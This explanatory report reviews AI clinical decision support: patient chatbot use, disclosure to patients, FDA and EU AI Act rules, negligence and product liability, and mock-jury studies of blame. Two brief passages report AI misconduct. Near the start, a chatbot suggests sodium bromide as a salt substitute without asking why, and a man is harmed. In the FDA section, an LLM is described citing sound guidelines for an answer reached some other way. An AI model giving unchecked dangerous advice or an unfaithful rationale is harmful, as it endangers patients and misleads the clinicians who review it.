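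Some of the most serious effects occur before any appointment. Shaw Local reports that a 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt, took sodium bromide, and was in an emergency room three months later with psychiatric symptoms. When the doctors who reported the case put a similar question to an old version of ChatGPT, it mentioned bromide without asking why they wanted to know. By contrast, KIOS reports that when Bethany Crystal asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs, it urged her to get help at once. She turned out to have a rare bleeding disorder.

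People tell such stories because they are striking, so they can't show what usually happens. To find that out, a trial would have to record ordinary visits with and without a chatbot's advice. The closest evidence is the Chinese trial of the chatbot PreA, which had favourable results. But PreA sent the specialist a full history, while a patient who uses ChatGPT at home may repeat only its conclusion.

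In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, who is responsible for AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, says he wants patients to show him their chats. He says the answers often go wrong because patients leave out context. A doctor who sees the question as well as the answer may notice within seconds that the patient never mentioned a kidney problem, instead of having to argue with the answer. The chat can also show what the patient is afraid of, which is useful to know in shared decision-making. However, long chats take time to read, and American privacy law does not protect records that patients upload to consumer chatbots the way it protects hospital files.

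If the doctor has also consulted a chatbot about the case, agreement between the doctor and the patient's chatbot may reassure the patient more than it should. The patient can take this into account only if the doctor mentions having consulted one.

### Whether to tell patients about the AI

Doctors often don't need to mention AI to a patient, just as they don't list the reference works they consult. But Ruprecht notes that chatbots now help draft visit summaries that patients can read online. A patient who finds a diagnosis there will assume that the doctor reached it and chose the words. The AMA's *Using health AI in the exam room* warns that mistakes with these tools can undermine trust and confuse patients about their diagnoses. A patient who learns of the AI only after a mistake may also wonder what else the doctor didn't mention.

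The Michigan survey gives another reason to tell patients when AI is used. People's choices changed with the AI's accuracy, its approval and the presence of a clinician, so these things evidently matter to them, but patients cannot ask about them if they don't know AI is involved. Doctors may fear losing patients' respect, as they lost colleagues' respect in the Johns Hopkins experiment. Patients might react differently from colleagues, but the trials described here cannot show whether they do, because they did not vary whether patients knew about the AI.

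A reasonable rule would be to tell patients when an AI's output affected the diagnosis or the recommended treatment, but not when it was used for tasks such as correcting a letter's grammar. A general notice in the registration forms would satisfy few patients and wouldn't help them find errors. It would be more useful to tell patients which facts the AI relied on and ask whether anything is missing. In the sepsis case, the daughter would have mentioned the seizure if the doctor had told her, "The computer flagged a possible infection, mainly because of a blood test we took when she arrived. Did anything happen just before that?"

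## Laws and professional rules on explanation and responsibility

Few laws would require a doctor who uses AI software in caring for a sepsis patient to mention it to the patient's daughter. Most rules on AI explanations concern what the software's user can see. Under these rules, the explanation helps determine other matters, such as whether a regulator must review the software or who pays when a patient is harmed.

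### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation in American law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software for diagnosis or treatment can count as one. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
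3. It supports a health professional's decision, not a patient's.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, describes how a tool could meet the fourth condition. Developers should say who it is for, name its inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected values.

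One example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer discloses its purpose, its 100,000 training cases and a summary of its performance. The program still fails the fourth condition because doctors cannot see which inputs it used, which of them influenced the advice, or whether the test data were independent of the training data.

A program that fails this test is not banned but remains a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. This rule does not require a device to give reasons, so the law requires an explanation mainly where the doctor's review replaces the FDA's.

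Software for urgent decisions cannot use the exemption. The FDA reasons that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. It gives sepsis alarms as an example, so the software in the invented sepsis case would count as a device regardless of the quality of its bar chart.

Software outside FDA regulation previously had to offer a list of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency will tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. For instance, a program may suggest one antibiotic. It may also predict a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not the risk over the next 24 hours.

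The radiology experiment gave little support to the old preference for lists, because a list of five diagnoses misled doctors far more often than a single answer did. A weakness of the new rule is that the developer will usually judge that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees no alternative may not question that judgement.

Another change was mostly one of form. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, without saying when a decision becomes "time critical". Covington, also a law firm, adds that the guidance neglects AI and tools for patients. The guidance mentions AI only as one technique a developer might have to describe, and sets no test of whether a written rationale reflects how the software reached its answer.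 An LLM could cite sound guidelines for an answer it reached some other way, and its advice would still look reviewable.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two groups of these systems. One covers products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, including several in education.

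Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires the "deployer", such as a hospital or school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, ensure that any input data it controls are relevant, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the AI helps to make decisions about them.

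None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

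The same regulation softened an existing duty on all deployers, who must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. This is in tension with oversight, which works only if the overseer understands the output.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, deployers must give a person affected by a decision "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

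The right covers fewer clinical systems than one might expect.

| System | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes |
| Checks who is eligible for a health screening | Yes |
| Identifies people who may need preventive care, without deciding eligibility | Generally no |
| Reads scans or recommends treatment, and is high-risk only as a medical device | No |
| Decides school admissions or evaluates learning outcomes | Yes |
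| Watches for cheating in tests | Yes |
| Warns that a pupil may fail the year | Unclear |

The two entries on screening and preventive care follow examples from the European Commission, and Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* discusses the entry on emergency triage. A sepsis alarm might fall under the triage entry if the hospital used it to decide whom to see first, but probably not if it only monitored patients already in a bed. Ankolekar says the AI Act requires explanations from deployers of high-risk systems in general. That is too broad, because many clinical systems are high-risk only as medical devices.

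Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July regulation did not change it, but the rules that define an Annex III system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A hospital could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain, and the exemption for older systems may protect it for longer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several countries have yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some of these systems.

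### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

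The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would suffice, because she needed an explanation concise enough to help her contest the decision. The Court suggested that the company could tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. For the sepsis patient, a similar explanation could give her predicted risk if her lactate had been normal.

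The word "actually" in effect requires a faithful explanation. A company also cannot avoid giving one just by claiming a trade secret. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court can examine the protected information in private.

The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, which makes it difficult for patients to rely on. Ankolekar points out the paradox that having a doctor in charge, which should protect patients, weakens their claim to an explanation. In an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it. A patient might argue the same about a score that staff almost always follow, but the argument is much harder to make when a doctor has examined the patient.

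The AI Act avoids this paradox. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. Even when a doctor made the decision, patients can use the GDPR to get a copy of their data. If the hospital stored the AI's output in the record, patients may find a wrong input in that copy.

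### Negligence and AI advice

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused harm as a result. American courts generally ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and rely on expert witnesses for the answer. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way (the *Bolam* test of 1957). Since *Bolitho* (1997), that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis.

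Neither standard treats AI advice as an excuse. Applying these general principles to a patient who came to harm gives the following likely results.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, which was right | Rejected it | Negligent, unless there was a good reason |
| Usual care, which turned out badly | Followed it | Not negligent |
| Unusual care, which was wrong | Followed it | Negligent, unless other doctors would defend it |
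| Unusual care, which was right | Rejected it and gave usual care | Not negligent |

A doctor who mainly wants to avoid being sued should therefore follow AI advice only when it matches usual practice. That removes much of the benefit of an AI that is more accurate than usual practice. But the legal standard can change. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tug owner liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them. If Emanuel and his co-authors are right about AI's accuracy, doctors who don't consult it could one day be found negligent.

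An AI's explanation can count against the doctor who received it. If the explanation showed that a test was out of date and the doctor ignored this, the patient's lawyer will ask why. If the AI had given only a score, the doctor would have had less to notice, although the lawyer could still ask why anyone trusted the score.

Teachers rarely face such claims. American courts have generally refused to award damages for poor teaching, so a family usually has to appeal the decision instead.

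### The developer's liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its instructions and foreseeable use.

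Proving a defect in an AI system is hard for an outsider, so the directive allows a court to order the developer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive does not cover doctors' services, and a hospital that only uses the software is not its manufacturer. Software sold before 9 December is still covered by the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have eased negligence claims involving AI.

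### Professional codes and records

Medical regulators, like the AMA's framework, place responsibility on the doctor. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised holding the doctor, not the developer, responsible for harm from AI advice. It expects doctors to be able to give a reason for following the advice. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI.

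The duties on record-keeping are less specific. The General Medical Council asks for clear, accurate notes that include the findings and decisions, but its list does not mention AI. The note in the sepsis case, which left out the software, might well meet this standard. Social Work England, which regulates social workers in England, requires them to document how they arrive at decisions, so a social worker who relied on a risk score would have to mention it. Since September 2025, Texas has required doctors who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use.

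In schools, England's Department for Education holds both the person who produces an AI-assisted document and their organisation responsible for its quality. Britain's exam boards let teachers use AI to help mark coursework, but not as the sole marker.

The most useful rule for parents, which is older than any of these and does not mention AI, comes from American special education law. A school must send parents written notice before it changes a child's services or refuses to change them. In the notice, the school must explain its decision, describe each assessment, record or report it relied on, and list the options the team rejected, with reasons. If the school relied partly on an AI's reading of test scores, it arguably has to say so, and the parents then know what to question.

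### A wrong recommendation accepted by a team

Suppose that in late 2027 a tumour board at a public hospital in Ireland discusses a 63-year-old man. EU law applies there, and Irish negligence law resembles England's. Software first sold that year recommends a full dose of a chemotherapy drug that the kidneys remove from the body. Its explanation lists the tumour's stage, the man's age and "kidney function: normal", a result dated nine months earlier. A test at another hospital three weeks before the meeting showed that his kidneys were failing, but the result is in a scanned letter that the software cannot read. Nobody objects to the recommendation, and the minutes say "Full-dose chemotherapy, agreed by team." The drug permanently damages his nerves.

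The oncologist who prescribed the drug is in the weakest position. A careful oncologist checks recent kidney function before giving such a drug, and the screen showed that the test result was old. The board's agreement is a poor defence, because its other members relied on the same result and nobody had considered the dose for a man with failing kidneys.

The colleagues' liability depends on what each undertook to do. In *Wilsher* (1986), the English Court of Appeal declined to judge a medical team by a single collective standard. A surgeon who advised only on whether to operate probably did nothing wrong, but a pharmacist whom the board had asked to check the dose would have a case to answer.

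A colleague outside the meeting can also owe the patient a duty. American courts have often found no duty where a doctor gave informal advice about a patient they never saw. But in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), Minnesota's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital doctor whom a nurse practitioner had telephoned to seek a patient's admission. The patient was not admitted and died of sepsis. The specialist in the invented sepsis case could not safely assume that a telephone opinion carries no liability.

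The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and may have been negligent itself if it knew that the software could not read scanned letters and did not warn staff. The AI Act's duty on input data would strengthen that argument, but it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

The developer could be liable under the new directive even if it took all reasonable care. Old test results are common in medical records, so a court might find that software lacks the safety people can expect if it reports an old result as "normal" and recommends a full dose. The developer would argue that the software displayed the date of the test. If the court found a defect, the oncologist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. The patient could claim the whole loss from either the hospital or the developer, which could then dispute how much each should bear.

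All this assumes that the patient finds out about the software, which the minutes do not mention. Article 86 would not help him, because a system that recommends treatment is high-risk only as a medical device, and the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply because doctors made the decision. The directive gives him three years to sue once he knows of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so unless another law requires the hospital to keep them longer, they could be deleted before he consults a lawyer. One more sentence in the minutes, naming the software and the kidney result it used, would have preserved the claim, and might have prevented the injury if the person writing it had noticed the date of the result.

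### Whether the person can check

Many of these rules assume that someone who receives an explanation can check the advice. The experiments give little evidence that this is generally true. For example, the optometrists followed most of the wrong advice, even though one of their displays showed the model's whole calculation.

The FDA accepts that checking takes time, but treats lack of time as a barrier only for urgent decisions. Routine work can be just as rushed, as with the Chinese specialists who spent 15 seconds on a chatbot's report. The FDA expects users to have enough time and training, and says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. Software can therefore meet the fourth condition even if few doctors read the information it provides.

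Checking also requires evidence from outside the software. In the cancer case, the board could have acted on the date by calling the other hospital, which would have exposed the mistake. In the sepsis case, even the FDA's recommended display would not have pointed to the seizure, because it flags missing values only for inputs the model uses.

The American rule protects the professional who uses the software, and the European rights belong to the patient or pupil. None of these rules entitles a specialist colleague consulted by telephone to see the explanation, although that colleague may be the person best able to find the mistake.

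A rule that holds doctors responsible for AI errors is fair when the doctor could have found the error, but otherwise it mainly protects the developer. American law already tends to protect drug and device manufacturers in this way, because a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor.

Regulators could test whether explanations help users catch wrong advice instead of assuming that they do. Before exempting a product from review, regulators could require the developer to give intended users realistic cases, some with wrong advice, and count how many errors the users catch with and without the explanation. For software that teams will use, the test should include colleagues who hear only the user's summary.

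## Evidence on who is blamed when AI advice is wrong

In an American malpractice trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor acted reasonably, and any AI advice the doctor received is one of the facts it considers. Too few real cases have reached a verdict to show how jurors weigh that advice, so researchers have presented hypothetical lawsuits to people eligible for jury duty.

### Accepting or rejecting a dose

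In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an approved AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

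Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | Dose the AI advised | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
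|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first American sample, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points whether the doctor gave the standard dose (5.77 − 4.55) or a nonstandard one (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68, so participants gave the AI's agreement nearly twice as much weight as medical custom. By 2023 the two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29, perhaps because attitudes to AI had changed, though the second study also worded its question differently.

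In 2020, participants rated a doctor who gave the usual dose against the AI's advice as less reasonable than one who followed its advice and gave five times as much, even though under the general principles of negligence a doctor is safest giving usual care whatever the AI recommends. In the later samples, the difference between those two doctors could be due to chance, so rejecting unusual advice still gave the doctor no clear protection. The German doctors were no harsher on the fivefold dose than lay people, who might not realise how dangerous it can be.

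Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was wrong for the patient in both scenarios where the doctor accepted it. This means American participants were most lenient towards doctors who had followed bad advice.

### Overruling a correct warning

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist misses a stroke patient's brain bleed and the patient sues.

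| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its error rate | about a third |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist far more than its agreement helped. The drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance if the groups were about the same size.

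The error rate in the table is the share of the AI's "no bleed" results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks such figures help radiologists because people otherwise treat AI as "magic". That explanation makes sense when the radiologist has contradicted the AI, but in this version both missed the bleed. If the AI rarely misses a bleed, people may instead have taken its miss as a sign that this one was hard to see.

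A jury also sees only the warning that turned out to be right, even if the radiologist had correctly dismissed dozens of false alarms before it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Only 12 found its rate of false alarms acceptable, and only two trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. To judge fairly whether a radiologist should have dismissed a warning, jurors would need to know what share of the tool's warnings are false.

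*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 people that tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects whether people blame the radiologist. In every case, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected the warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already on display, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did, which is close to the figure for no AI in the earlier experiment.

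Participants apparently gave the second radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, even though that radiologist had missed the bleed twice and the patient was no better off. This gives doctors a legal reason to decide before they see the AI's output, as Kempt and Nagel recommend, although the experiments with professionals found little difference in accuracy between deciding before and after seeing it.

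None of these experiments varied whether the AI gave reasons or whether the doctor asked a colleague, though both would be easy to add. If the AI outlined the suspected bleed, the radiologist might look more careless for rejecting the warning, but the rejection might look reasonable if a colleague also saw no bleed.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person takes the blame and protects the system and its makers from it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot switched itself off and the pilots suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused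 on the pilots' errors.

The idea includes two testable claims. One is that people blame a human more than an equally involved AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but weren't told which member had caused it. They assigned the human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a human colleague.

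In medical surveys, the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often name developers and institutions, according to *From Assistance to Autonomy*. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and manufacturer to share responsibility.

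The jury experiments offer less support for the other claim, that people blame the human even when that person had little control. If people routinely blamed doctors for an AI's mistakes, doctors who followed its wrong advice should have been rated poorly, but they received some of the best ratings. Doctors who had used their control to overrule the AI were judged most harshly. However, the experiments asked only about the doctor, so they can't show how participants would have divided the blame between doctor and developer.

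A fairer test would vary how much chance the doctor had to check the advice. Participants could read that the doctor had either two minutes or twenty, and that the AI showed either its inputs or only a score. If the crumple zone is real, a doctor with two minutes and only a score would get almost as much blame as one who could have found the mistake.

### Doctors who expect the blame

The British Shared CAIRE project studied how liability affects doctors who use AI. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes the project's mock consultations, in which 21 doctors specialising in diabetes or obstetrics each saw three patients played by actors. Depending on their specialty, the doctors had to decide whether to start insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. The researchers had written the AI's output in advance, and in some cases it contradicted clinical guidance.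 The six set-ups ranged from no AI to a chatbot that agreed a plan with the patient before the doctor became involved.

All the doctors said they would be liable if a patient came to harm. The actors most often named the doctor too. Independent clinicians who reviewed transcripts named the doctor in 30 of 67 answers, but others said it would depend on the harm or that the hospital would be responsible. Lawton and colleagues call the doctor a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip. They think the doctors' expectation is legally correct in Britain, where the EU's new product liability rules do not apply.

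They also describe "algorithmic deference", which means following advice against one's own judgement to avoid having to justify rejecting it. This differs from automation bias because the doctor doesn't believe the AI. One doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and exercise. Another said the AI "made me second guess myself quite a lot", which sounds more like honest doubt than self-protection. The project did not count how often such pressure or doubt changed a decision.

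The doctors generally preferred a version that showed relevant facts and risk figures without recommending anything. Lawton and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals buy only tools of this kind until Britain reforms product liability. They want companies that sell tools with recommendations to compensate doctors held liable for following them. They also want hospitals to state in writing that doctors need not defer to an AI.

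The case for compensation is strong, because the company controls the design and the doctor does not. The case that removing recommendations would relieve the pressure on doctors is weaker. A London GP interviewed for *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* used a tool that estimates the risk of various cancers, and asked, "Do I need to do everything that they've told me to do?" A lawyer can ask why a doctor ignored a risk figure just as easily as a recommendation. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, is linked to a body that defends doctors against claims, which may explain the emphasis on doctors' legal risk.

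### From mock juries to courts

Experiments with mock jurors are better at comparing two versions of a case than at predicting the outcome of either. Mock jurors read about a page and answer alone, while real jurors hear opposing experts, see the patient and argue with one another. Real jurors also have to reach a verdict even if they have misunderstood the evidence, whereas Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing comprehension checks. Including those people did not change the result.

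Juror studies also start with cases where the patient has already been harmed, but a doctor's overall risk depends on how often each choice causes harm as well as how jurors judge it. Following the AI could look better in court and still lead to more lawsuits if its advice is bad. Many malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, although what the two sides expect a jury to do affects the settlement.

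Court rulings do little to fill these gaps. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The best-known ruling on unexplained scores concerns schools. Houston's school district had used scores from a private company, SAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS calculated the scores with a statistical formula that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. It kept the formula secret, and the teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores.

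In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. He rejected their other claims, including that using the scores was irrational. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on unverifiable scores.

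The district's legal position weakened because it had relied on a number it could not explain to the people affected, and the company's trade secret did not excuse this. The case never established that any teacher's score was wrong. The ruling is encouraging for a teacher or patient in a dispute with a public body, but it relied on a constitutional protection for public employees' jobs, so it would not help someone suing a private doctor for negligence.

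In a more recent case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families allege that the American insurer used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for nursing care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract continue. The policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. The question was therefore whether a professional had made the decision, regardless of how good the program's reasons were.

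Cases like these can establish a legal principle, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone is blamed. Courts make no ruling on fault when a claim settles privately, or when patients never bring one because they don't know AI was involved.

### Following, consulting or leaving the AI out

The jury experiments give doctors a reason to follow AI advice, but little evidence suggests that fear of blame makes them do so routinely. In Penda's clinics, officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts that a panel reviewed. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested the effect of responsibility directly. Liu and Wu gave 96 doctors in China ten written cases and showed them advice and reasons from GPT-5.2 after their first diagnosis. Four groups of 24 doctors received different messages about who was responsible.

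| Message about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible did not make them more accurate. They were also less likely to agree with the AI or change their diagnoses than doctors in the groups with shared responsibility or reminders. This is the opposite of algorithmic deference, though doctors in an online experiment do not risk a lawsuit. The shared-responsibility group's lower score could be due to chance.

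The reminders worked best, but they may have helped simply by making doctors stop and think again. Doctors who got reminders changed their diagnoses about as often as those who shared responsibility, and both groups had advice from the same AI, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points. Liu and Wu do not explain this difference, and a larger trial should check it.

Consulting a colleague is the traditional way to share responsibility, and Peterson thinks this is a common reason for asking. There is little evidence that it works. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people held a decision-maker slightly less responsible for following selfish advice from a human than from an AI, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and did not punish the decision-maker any less. But selfishness is very different from an honest medical mistake,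 and in court a colleague's agreement could be evidence that a reasonable doctor would have done the same.

One doctor in the Shared CAIRE project said they would probably have phoned a diabetes colleague or looked up the guidance if they hadn't had the AI. The AI made the doctor more confident, but it could not share the responsibility. A doctor thinking about liability might therefore still call a colleague for protection after getting an answer from the AI.

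Doctors also have a motive to leave the AI out of the record. In the brain scan experiment, the share of people who sided with the patient was about 18 percentage points lower when AI was not mentioned than when the AI had found the bleed. Colleagues' lower opinion of doctors who use AI adds to the motive. In the Shared CAIRE consultations, doctors did not tell the patient about the AI in 41 of 53 cases, and one doctor had decided not to mention a suggestion that went against their own judgement. Lawton and colleagues defend this discretion, arguing that such disagreements could worry patients, but patients who are not told miss a chance to ask why the two opinions differed.

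None of these studies measured how often doctors omit AI advice from their notes, and a doctor who doesn't mention the advice to a patient may still record it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the scan, which makes them difficult to omit and gives a radiologist who disagrees good reason to write down why. A doctor who consults a chatbot on their own phone leaves no such record in the hospital's files.

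Doctors have the opposite incentive when they have followed the AI's advice, because mentioning its support makes the decision look more reasonable. Doctors who wanted to protect themselves would record the AI's advice when it agreed with them and omit it otherwise. Anyone who later used those notes to evaluate the AI would see almost no cases in which it disagreed with a doctor.
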